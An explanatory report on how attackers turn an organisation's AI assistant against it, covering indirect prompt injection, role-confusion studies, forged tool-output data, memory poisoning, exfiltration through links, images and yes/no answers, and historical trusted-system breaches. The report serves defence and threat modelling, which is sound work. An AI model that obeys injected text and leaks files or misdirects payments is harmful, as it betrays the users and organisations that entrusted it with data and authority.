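# How attackers turn an organisation's trusted AI platform against it

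## What an AI platform is trusted with, and how that trust can be misused

An organisation's AI platform is an AI model together with the data sources, tools, memory, accounts and settings through which the organisation uses it. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and writes its output one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. On its own, the model can only produce text. It becomes useful to a business and attractive to attackers once the software around it fetches the company's mail and files for it to read and carries out the steps it proposes. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as search, email or code.

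An attacker can sometimes misuse a platform like this by getting text into the model's input, without breaking into it in the usual sense. If that text steers the model, the attacker can use whatever the organisation has entrusted to the platform.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks the company's assistant to find what a supplier wrote this week about a new contract and to draft a reply. Microsoft describes how its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, handles such a request. The employee types a prompt in an application such as Word. Copilot searches the organisation's data for relevant material and adds it to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the model's response to the application.

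Microsoft says the added material can come from emails, files, chats, meetings, customer accounts, the public web and anything the user attaches. Copilot can also remember things about the user between conversations. A connector is a link that lets the platform read from or act in another system, such as a mailbox or a customer database.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents add to this sequence. In each pass, the software sends the model a context, which is all the text the model is given at once. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The software appends the user's request and sends everything to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and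 specifies what to do with it. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the updated context back. In the purchasing example, the first call might search the mailbox, the second open an attachment and the third save a draft. By then the context contains sentences by the developer, the employee and the supplier, one after another.

Each tool call also has to run under some account. According to Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its service for building agents, an agent can act on behalf of a signed-in user, with access only to what that user can access, or run unattended under its own identity, with permissions assigned by an administrator. Copilot uses the signed-in user's permissions when it retrieves information, which stops one employee from reading another's files through the assistant. This does not stop a supplier's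 email from inducing the assistant to fetch a file that the employee is allowed to open.

The platform's control plane consists of the standing instructions, permissions, connectors and agent definitions that govern it. The purchasing employee never sees these settings.

### Belief, access and authority

People believe the platform's answers. An employee who reads in a summary that a supplier has accepted a penalty clause will probably not check the full correspondence. Microsoft advises users to review the sources and confirm critical details before they act. This is sensible, but users who did so for every answer would save little time. An attacker who can shape the answer can therefore sway a decision without touching any other system. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the model as a layer between users and information that is easy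 to manipulate and that users may rely on too much. They thought the danger was greatest when an answer is hard to verify, for instance because it draws on long documents or foreign-language sources.

The platform may also read confidential data. To steal that data, an attacker needs an exit channel, which is any way for data to leave the platform and reach a place the attacker can see, such as an outgoing email.

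The platform may also act under an employee's authority or its own. An attacker then tries to make it do something, such as make a payment, change a record or send a message from a real colleague's address.

Keeping these kinds of trust separate helps when judging a particular platform, because many platforms have one and lack another. A chatbot that answers questions from a public handbook can mislead people, but it holds no secrets that could leak. A single attack can also exploit more than one kind of trust. To steal a file by email, the attacker needs an assistant that can both read the file and send the message. The threats that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 include all three goals, under the names manipulated content, information gathering and intrusion, along with others such as attacks that make the model unusable.

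### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no right to instruct the model. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the platform, which could be a company's public chatbot. In the indirect form, the attacker places it in material the AI will read for somebody else, such as an email, document or web page. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) popularised the name for attacks on programs that joined a user's text to a ready-made prompt. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in 2023 and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

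*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the hypothetical example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV instructing the model to approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the data it was meant to assess as an instruction.

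A human recruiter reading that line would know that the candidate had written it. This is harder for the model to identify, because it receives everything in its context as a single sequence of tokens. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label each stretch as the system prompt, the user's words or a tool's output. They train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's words, and to use information from tool output without following instructions in it. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and nothing in the model's architecture enforces the distinctions they mark.

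Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put this limit in mathematical form. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a given word yields the same list whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that an ideal observer has to say which is which from the model's internal numbers alone. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

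½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text produce entirely separate sets of internal states and 0 if they produce the same ones equally often. With a TV of 0.98 the observer is wrong 1% of the time. That sounds tolerable, except that an attacker can go looking for the 1%.

The proof is strongest for single tokens, where the overlap is certain. In later stages of processing, the numbers representing each word also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume some overlap there instead of deriving it. Their theorem shows that a model of this kind cannot guarantee perfect separation of the two kinds of text. It does not estimate how often a real model fails to separate them, and it does not cover designs whose structure keeps them apart.

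### How models judge who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the failure inside real models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped each of many passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags in turn. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag around a passage from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

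Next, Ye and colleagues applied the probes to real conversations in four models. They relabelled user-written text as tool output, the form in which a command hidden in a web page reaches an agent. If the models relied on the tags to identify roles, the probes should have classed nearly all of this text as tool output. Instead, the probes gave a probability of 76 to 88% on average that it was user text, and no more than 20% that it was tool output. These models were identifying the speaker mainly by how the text sounded. The researchers call this role confusion, in which text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

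Attacks succeeded more often when the hidden command registered as more like user text. The researchers gave an agent web pages to summarise and hid in them a command to send out a secret file. They kept the command fixed and varied the framing around it, using 212 templates. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) was 2% in the group where the command registered as least like user text and 70% in the group where it registered as most like it.

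That is a correlation, and a framing could in principle work on a model in a way the probe does not capture. A further experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers planted forged passages in the style of a model's own step-by-step reasoning, and these succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the passages to keep the argument but drop the style, the success rate fell to 10%. The probe measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size), so the largest current systems may separate roles better.

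Models can have some sense of the difference between an order and a quotation. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same command, once as a request to carry out and once as a note to summarise. Probes could tell the two apart from the models' internal states, even after the researchers reversed which role went with quotation marks. The probes scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Altering this internal signal in the middle layers of one of the models never reversed its choice of tool, but altering it several layers later did so in 82 to 98% of cases. So a model can carry a usable signal in layers where that signal does not yet control what the model does.

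The two studies are compatible. Yu and colleagues used the wording of the request to indicate the role, whereas Ye and colleagues made the wording conflict with the tag and found that the wording had more effect. The second situation matters more to a defender because the attacker chooses the wording.

### Misleading a model without giving it orders

Choi and colleagues showed that planted text need not contain an instruction, because it can pass for trusted data. In their example, the body of an email imitates the format in which the mail tool reports messages, so the model processes part of the body as a second email from a colleague who never sent one. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information. Against agents with strong defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and this method in up to 50%. Choi and colleagues classify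 the method as indirect prompt injection, although it contains no instruction that a filter could detect.

Plain wrong answers can have a similar effect. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models adopted supplied answers even after internally establishing that they were invalid, at rates of 93 to 100% in tests built on logical constraints. This matters most for the first kind of trust, because an attacker who wants just to sway a decision may only need to put a convincing falsehood in the right document.

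### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the underlying problem, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so staff had given it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

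No single part had malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its own files, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Almost every part of the story has a counterpart in an AI assistant.

| Part of the story | Hardy's compiler | An AI assistant |
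|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The assistant with its tools |
| Its authority | A licence to write in the system directory | Access to mail, files and business systems |
| The proper use of that authority | Recording statistics | Carrying out the employee's request |
| The person without authority | A user with no right to the billing file | A stranger who can send an email |
| What that person supplies | A file name | Text that reads like a request |
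| The check that passes | The compiler may write in this directory | The assistant's account may open this file |
| The damage | Lost billing records | A leaked file or an unauthorised payment |

The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Hardy favoured capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics, so it could not mix them up. This works because the compiler's programmers knew which output belonged to whom and only lacked a way to express it. A language model would first have to identify whose instruction it was about to follow, and role confusion makes that unreliable.

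The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical attack. A company lets an agent handle purchase approvals and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's usual work, so the company is slow to notice.

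### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL into an input such as the name field of a web form. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into a query, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Willison wrote in a 2022 post that he hoped language models would get something similar. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' current architecture.

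David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to favour instructions from the proper source, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but each of these methods tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Filters that look for known phrases work especially badly because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

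He prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, though he cautions that a language model is "inherently confusable", whereas a classical deputy can be repaired. An owner should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can call. He suggests that a task may be a poor one for a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after careful design. He says a full cure "may never" come, and the advice holds as long as there is none. He also recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few of those sites had protected themselves, and he fears that AI is heading the same way.

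### Threats of a different kind

Criminals' use of AI as a tool and the theft of model weights are both different from turning an organisation's own platform against it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns in separate guidance that criminals build models into their own operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. The victim of such an attack need not use AI at all. Someone who steals model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, gets a copy of the model, but not the mailbox, files and permissions that make a company's platform worth attacking.

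Malware that borrows the name of an AI product is easy to confuse with this report's subject because it also exploits trust in AI. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a July 2026 campaign that hit more than 29 organisations. The attackers built a fake download page for the desktop version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and published it on the genuine claude.ai site through a feature that lets any user share small web pages. People who searched for the program found the page and installed malware. The attack relied on their trust in a familiar name and a real web address, and did not involve an AI assistant following an attacker's instructions. Huntress recommends that businesses take measures such as allowing only approved applications to run, which protect employees' computers but do not change the AI platform.

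## What earlier attacks on trusted systems teach

Security companies often present attacks on AI platforms as the latest step in a long history. CSO Online's *6 ways attackers abuse AI services to hack your business* (2026) compares them to the abuse of PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, and quotes an executive who calls the new method "living off the AI land". The comparison rests on a broader claim that attackers move toward whatever organisations trust most. If that is true, a company should expect more attacks on its AI platform as it gives the platform more to do. Most of the experts in the article work for companies that sell security products, so the claim is worth checking against older cases.

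### Payment messages

Banks use Swift, a messaging network they jointly own, to send each other payment instructions. A bank that receives an authenticated Swift message treats it as a genuine order from the sender. In February 2016, thieves used the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to send authenticated messages ordering the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out money from Bangladesh Bank's account. They tried to take nearly $1 billion and got away with $81 million, which went to accounts in the Philippines. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it.

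US prosecutors allege that the attack began in January 2015, when the thieves emailed the bank's staff a job application with a link to a supposed CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the intruders had a hidden way back into the network, and on 29 January 2016 they reached the system that handled Swift messages. They also planted malware that interfered with the printed confirmations and the database where staff would have seen the payments.

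Swift told its customers that attackers had compromised banks' own systems and obtained valid operator credentials there, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Nobody had broken into Swift's own network. In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, the U.S. Department of Justice blames a hacking team sponsored by North Korea's government. It alleges that the same team got into several other banks between 2015 and 2018 and tried to steal at least $1 billion in all.

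Until then, Swift had largely left banks to secure their own ends of the network. It now drew up mandatory security controls and required every user to confirm full compliance by the end of 2018. For some years it accepted the banks' own statements that they complied. Members have needed an independent assessment since July 2021, more than five years after the theft, according to Verizon's factsheet *SWIFT independent assessment*.

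### Software updates

Companies usually install their suppliers' updates without inspecting them, because waiting leaves known flaws open. M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file taxes. Attackers got into its maker's update servers and sent customers a hidden back door with the regular updates. On 27 June 2017 they used the back door to release NotPetya, malware that scrambled a computer's data beyond recovery and spread by itself to other machines on the same network.

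A multinational could lose computers around the world because one Ukrainian office ran M.E.Doc. The shipping company Maersk told shareholders to expect a cost of $200 million to $300 million. In 2020, a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers put the combined losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week after the attack, but wider changes in how suppliers build software came only after the SolarWinds case.

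SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors a company's network and needs wide access to do so. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted a back door into Orion while SolarWinds was assembling the finished program. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates and shipped them between March and June 2020. Once installed, the back door stayed idle for up to two weeks and then disguised its traffic as Orion's.

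SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the altered program. The intruders went further into only a small number of those networks. The White House said these included nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

After the attack, SolarWinds began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to alter all of them in the same way. In May 2021, a presidential order required US agencies to demand evidence of secure development from their software suppliers.

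### Remote management

Many small businesses hire a service provider to manage their computers, and the provider controls all its clients' machines from one console. Kaseya's VSA, a program for this purpose, installs whatever the console sends to each machine, with full rights. On 2 July 2021 a ransomware group exploited flaws in VSA servers that service providers ran themselves, and sent out an encryption program disguised as a routine update. The program landed in one of VSA's working folders, which Kaseya had asked customers to exempt from antivirus scanning, as the security company Sophos pointed out.

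Kaseya said the attack hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses that those customers served. Dutch researchers had warned the company about flaws in VSA in April, and it was still working on the last fixes when the attack began. It released a patch on 11 July. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised service providers to require a second login factor and to put remote management tools behind a firewall or on a separate network.

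### Identity systems

Many organisations use Microsoft's Active Directory as the identity system on their own networks, to control who can log in and what they can open. In September 2024 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on attacks against Active Directory. It covers 17 techniques, which can give an intruder total control of an organisation's systems, according to Tenable's *Active Directory Under Attack*. In one of them, the Golden Ticket attack, the intruder steals the secret used to validate login tickets and can then forge a ticket for anyone.

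Capturing a directory usually exposes only one organisation, but it exposes nearly everything in it. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, describes in *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) how ransomware groups create administrator accounts that bypass second-factor checks, then destroy the backups that would let the victim recover without paying. It advises companies to disconnect their backup systems, and the systems that run their virtual machines, from Active Directory, so that an intruder who takes over the directory does not automatically get those systems too. Tenable, which sells monitoring for Active Directory, recommends continuous monitoring and least privilege, which means giving each account or program only the access its current task needs.

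The theft of a Microsoft signing key had a similar effect on a far larger scale. Microsoft's servers use tokens signed with such a key to identify who has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US government's official account, describes how a group called Storm-0558 used the stolen key to forge tokens in May and June 2023. The board considers the group affiliated with China. Storm-0558 read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

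Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business mail too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. When the board completed its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

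A customer, the State Department, noticed the intrusion. Its security team had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only with a premium licence. The activity could have been normal and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or taken over a device, and needed ten more days to discover the forged tokens. The board recommended that cloud providers supply adequate logs by default at no extra charge. Joyce (2024), who sat on the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative as part of its response.

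### Built-in administration tools

PowerShell differs from these systems because attackers do not have to compromise it. Administrators use it to run commands on Windows machines, so it is already installed and its activity looks routine. An intruder who already has some access can use it to search files, download other tools and reach more machines, without installing a program that antivirus software might recognise. Security specialists call this living off the land.

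This method is too general for a sensible victim count, but Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports how often investigators see it. PowerShell appeared in 24.0% of cases in 2025, just behind the older Windows Command Shell at 26.2%. Some attackers get employees to run the commands for them by showing them a web page that supposedly fixes a fault or verifies a meeting invitation.

Companies could not simply remove PowerShell, because their own administrators depend on it. In 2022 American, British and New Zealand agencies advised keeping it, restricting what it can run and logging its use. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a blog post that shares its title with Mandiant's report, recommends learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it.

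### What the cases have in common

In each case the attackers used authority that organisations had concentrated for good reasons. Managing hundreds of offices from one console is cheaper than visiting them, and running one directory is easier than keeping a separate password list on every server. An attacker who captures the console or the directory can reach all of those offices or servers just as easily.

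The borrowed authority also made the attackers' actions look legitimate. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York received properly authenticated messages, and SolarWinds' customers installed a properly signed update. Both passed technical checks because the checks verified their origin, which was genuine. Hardy's compiler likewise used a valid permission when it overwrote the billing file.

When attackers were detected, the evidence tended to come from outside the system they had captured. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped a payment even though the sender's computers had authenticated it. Logins with the forged tokens appeared valid, but the State Department caught them by looking at who was opening its mail. At Bangladesh Bank, by contrast, the confirmations came from the same machines the thieves controlled.

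One compromise led to many victims only when the attackers compromised a supplier. Even then, the number of possible victims was a poor guide to the number of actual ones. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any Exchange Online mailbox but targeted those of 22 organisations, and the SolarWinds intruders followed up on perhaps one infected customer in a hundred. Both groups were spies, who gain little from extra victims and risk discovery with each one. By contrast, the ransomware group that attacked through Kaseya wanted as many paying victims as it could get, and NotPetya was designed to spread without its operators choosing each victim.

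Some attackers seem to seek out trusted systems deliberately. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that industry links Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes, and to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. If those links are right, one group has been seeking the means of proving identity for well over a decade. The North Korean team also chose the same kind of target repeatedly, attacking one bank after another.

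### How intrusions usually begin

These cases are famous because a trusted system failed badly. When an intruder guesses a password and copies a customer list, there is no official review. Anyone who argues from Bangladesh Bank and SolarWinds alone is therefore using a selected sample, and could find a similar list of disasters to support almost any theory of what attackers want.

Two yearly surveys provide a broader sample. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to autumn 2025. Mandiant's figures cover its own 2025 investigations in which it could work out how the intruder got in. The two companies use somewhat different categories.

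| How the intruder got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Using stolen or weak login details | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) |
| Pretexting, or winning trust with an invented story | 6% | No separate figure |
| Taking over a foothold from another attacker | No separate figure | 10% |
| Coming in through another organisation | Counted separately | 5% |

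Attackers used software flaws or login details in 44% of the breaches Verizon studied and 41% of Mandiant's cases. Phishing and pretexting are just as ordinary, and including them brings the totals to 66% and 58%.

The figure for passwords probably understates their importance. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon gave pretexting its own category this year, which explains part of the fall in credential abuse. The table also counts only the first step of each breach, while credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of the breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

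Attackers exploit many flaws because organisations are slow to patch them. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days. But prompt patching would not have stopped every attack. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw on average seven days before its patch comes out.

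The objection is right about how attackers get in, but the surveys' entry figures do not show what attackers look for afterwards. Classified by entry method, Bangladesh Bank was a phishing case and Kaseya an exploited flaw. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which give central access to a company's finances, operations or internal documents. An attack can therefore use an ordinary software flaw and still target a highly trusted system.

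Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, while Mandiant's figure for third-party compromise is 5%. Most of the gap is probably due to different definitions. The security blogger jcmunera (2026) explains in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Verizon includes breaches through a flaw in a supplier's product and thefts of data that a supplier was storing. Mandiant counts only cases where an attacker used access to one organisation to enter another. Verizon's figure is therefore a good measure of how much companies depend on others' security, but it does not mean that nearly half of breaches resemble the SolarWinds attack.

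The evidence supports a narrower claim than the security companies make. Phyllis Lee of the Center for Internet Security, quoted in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), says attackers "continue to prioritize the most reliable paths to compromise". Some of those paths are attractive because nobody is watching them. Kutscher describes spies who settle in routers and similar devices that usually lack security monitoring. Once inside, though, intruders often target whatever controls the most other systems, which explains why ransomware groups put so much effort into directories and backups.

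### Where the parallel with AI platforms holds

AI platforms fit that narrower claim fairly well. A platform that can search every mailbox, read the shared files and act in the finance system has the kind of concentrated authority that attackers sought in the older cases. Its activity also looks legitimate, because the company bought it to fetch documents and send messages.

Some early attacks closely follow the old methods. CSO Online describes a counterfeit connector, published in 2025, that claimed to link AI assistants to the email service Postmark. It worked as promised for 15 versions, until a one-line code change began diverting messages, including password resets and invoices, to the attacker. This is the M.E.Doc method on a small scale. The attacker did not need to fool a model, and neither did the thieves in the 2025 Salesloft Drift case, who stole the tokens that connected a sales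 chatbot to its customers' data.

QUIETVAULT, a program for stealing credentials, is closer to the abuse of PowerShell. Mandiant found it after attackers had tampered with a package that software developers download. The program checks the developer's machine for an AI command-line tool. If there is one, the program gives it a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files, and also looks for access tokens to copy to a public website. The AI tool saves the attacker some work, but the machine was compromised before the tool received the prompt.

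### Where it is weaker

The older systems were hard to reach, so these cases may overstate how hard it is to reach an AI assistant that reads incoming email. The team that robbed Bangladesh Bank was researching banks in the country by October 2014 but did not get to the Swift system until January 2016. The SolarWinds intruders had to get inside the company's build process. But anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to an assistant that reads that employee's email. The attacker's first message may reach the system that has the authority to act, without a foothold or a stolen password.

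In another respect, earlier attacks make attacking an AI platform look easier than it is. A forged token or a correctly authenticated payment message works every time until someone withdraws the key or closes the account, but text aimed at a model works only some of the time. Ye and colleagues found that the same hidden command can nearly always fail or usually succeed, depending on the wording around it. Criminals who prefer reliable methods therefore have a reason to stay with stolen passwords while those still work. Unreliability matters less to an attacker who can send a thousand emails at almost no cost and needs only one to succeed.

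The same unpredictability in AI agents makes defence harder. After years of PowerShell abuse, security teams know reasonably well which commands an accountant's computer should never run. An AI agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, so they have less of a normal pattern to compare its behaviour with.

Attacks on AI platforms differ from these earlier attacks most in how far the weakness can be repaired. Kaseya issued its patch nine days after the attack, and a provider that has lost a signing key can stop accepting that key. Suppliers also fix flaws of this kind in AI products. Microsoft, for instance, patched a way of extracting data from the consumer version of Copilot after the security company Varonis reported it. But such a patch closes only one route. The underlying weakness is that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, and, as David C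 argued, there is no equivalent fix for that. PowerShell is the better precedent here, because companies have had to keep using it and limit the damage.

### What the history can predict

The older cases are most useful for predicting what intruders will do with an AI platform once they are inside a company's network. Intruders have used nearly every other convenient tool they found there, and judging by QUIETVAULT, they will probably use AI tools too. Suppliers of widely used connectors are also likely to attract attackers, since compromising one supplier can affect many customers. Whether a compromise spreads that far will depend on who the attackers are and what they want.

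The cases are much less informative about outsiders who attack by sending text. None of the older systems took orders from whoever wrote to it, so their history cannot show how often such attacks succeed or how quickly they become common. Recent surveys do not fill the gap. Mandiant does not think that AI had begun to cause breaches directly by 2025, which is good evidence that attacks through AI platforms were not yet a leading cause of breaches. It is weaker evidence that they were rare, because Mandiant's list of entry routes has no category for them and investigators would have to file them under another heading. The data also stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot show whether such attacks have become more common since.

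Trust also does not determine when an attack will come. Swift had carried payment messages for almost four decades when thieves robbed Bangladesh Bank. The counterfeit Postmark connector appeared less than a year after the standard it was built on. For a company, the age of the technology matters less than who can get text to its AI platform and what the platform can then do.

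## Mapping who can reach the AI and what the AI can reach

Before anyone tests an attack on an AI platform, its owner can map who can get text into it and what it could do in response. The owner starts by listing every source the AI reads and who can write to each one, every data store it can open, every action it can take, the identity it acts under, and every channel through which data can leave. The owner then looks for paths that lead from an outsider, through the AI, to some harm.

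*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), by a researcher at the security company NCC Group, recommends treating the model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything the designers would deny an attacker. This pessimistic assumption suits a map, which should show what could happen if the model failed, regardless of how likely that is.

### Five lists for an accounts assistant

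In this invented example, a building company gives its accounts department an AI assistant. The assistant reads a shared folder of finance documents and the mailbox where suppliers send invoices. It looks up suppliers' bank details in the accounting system and prepares payments for a manager to release. It also sends suppliers short acknowledgements without anyone's approval, and it keeps notes on each supplier from one session to the next.

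For each source, the owner should ask who can add text to it. Anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox. Clerks save suppliers' PDF files in the shared folder, even though it looks internal. New suppliers fill in an online form, and the accounting system copies their answers into the supplier records.

The assistant's own notes also belong on the list, because it writes them after reading all of this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent reads in one session can corrupt its long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. In one experiment in the survey, attackers who could only send queries to an agent planted entries in its memory with a 98.2% success rate.

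The list of data should include everything the assistant's account can open, which is often more than it needs. For example, if the finance folder also contains the payroll, the assistant can read salaries even though nobody intended it to. The list of actions should include minor ones such as saving a note, since a person or another program may rely on that note later.

The damage a mistake can do depends on which account the assistant acts under. For example, an assistant might answer a clerk's questions using the clerk's permissions, but sort invoices at night under its own account, which an administrator, to save time, gave access to the whole finance folder.

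Accounts with broad permissions like this have caused security problems in real products. Tenable found that some tools in Dialogflow, Google's service for building chatbots, ran under a service account with wide permissions across Google's cloud. Anyone allowed to edit the tools could use that account to run programs they had no explicit permission to run. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compromised a single agent on Google's Vertex AI service and reached data across the customer's cloud project through the agent's default permissions.

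Exit channels are the easiest items to miss. The acknowledgement emails are an obvious one, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can also carry data out, even if it only loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. The stolen data can be part of the web address, so the attacker's server records it when the request arrives.

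Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes some less obvious ways for data to leave. Researchers got an agent in the note-taking program Notion to put a company's client data into a web search. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user opened them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to approved addresses, but one of these was Anthropic's file service, where an attacker with an account could collect stolen files.

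Even a yes-or-no answer can leak information. nccdavid describes a system that tells users only whether their joke is funny. An attacker who makes the verdict depend on a hidden text can work out each letter in at most five answers by halving the remaining alphabet each time. If the accounts assistant could reply only "accepted" or "queried", an attacker could still use those replies to extract data, though very slowly.

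| List | What the accounts assistant has | What the owner should note |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Invoice mailbox | Anyone can write to it |
| | Shared finance folder | Staff save suppliers' files in it |
| | Supplier records | Suppliers type some of the text |
| | Its own notes | They may repeat anything it has read |
| Data | Bank details, invoices and contracts | It needs these for its work |
| | Payroll | It does not need this, but can open it |
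| Actions | Preparing payments | A manager releases them |
| | Sending acknowledgements | Nobody checks them |
| | Writing notes | They influence later sessions |
| Identity | The clerk's account, by day | It can open what the clerk can open |
| | Its own account, at night | It can open the whole finance folder |
| Exit channels | Acknowledgements | They go to whoever wrote in |
| | Links and images in its answers | Data can leave when they load |

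### Tracing a path

The owner can start with a source that outsiders write to and ask what the assistant could do after reading their text. Suppose a thief registers as a supplier, sends a small invoice, and writes in the form's comment box that the company's cement supplier has changed banks. The accounting system copies the comment into the thief's record. At the end of the month, a clerk asks the assistant to prepare all the payments due. The assistant reads the records together, treats the comment as a notice from the finance team, and puts the thief's account number on the cement payment. The manager sees a familiar supplier and the right amount, and releases the payment.

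Working backwards from the worst outcome also helps, because it catches paths that a list of the assistant's permissions would miss. For a misdirected payment, the owner would ask where the account number comes from and who can change it at each of those places. The assistant might have no permission to change bank details, but a clerk who believes its summary of a forged letter could change them.

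### The lethal trifecta

Even this small assistant has more combinations of source, data and action than most owners will check one by one. Owners can use two rules of thumb to decide which to check first.

An agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send that data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The accounts assistant meets all three conditions because it can open bank details, reads strangers' emails, and replies to them.

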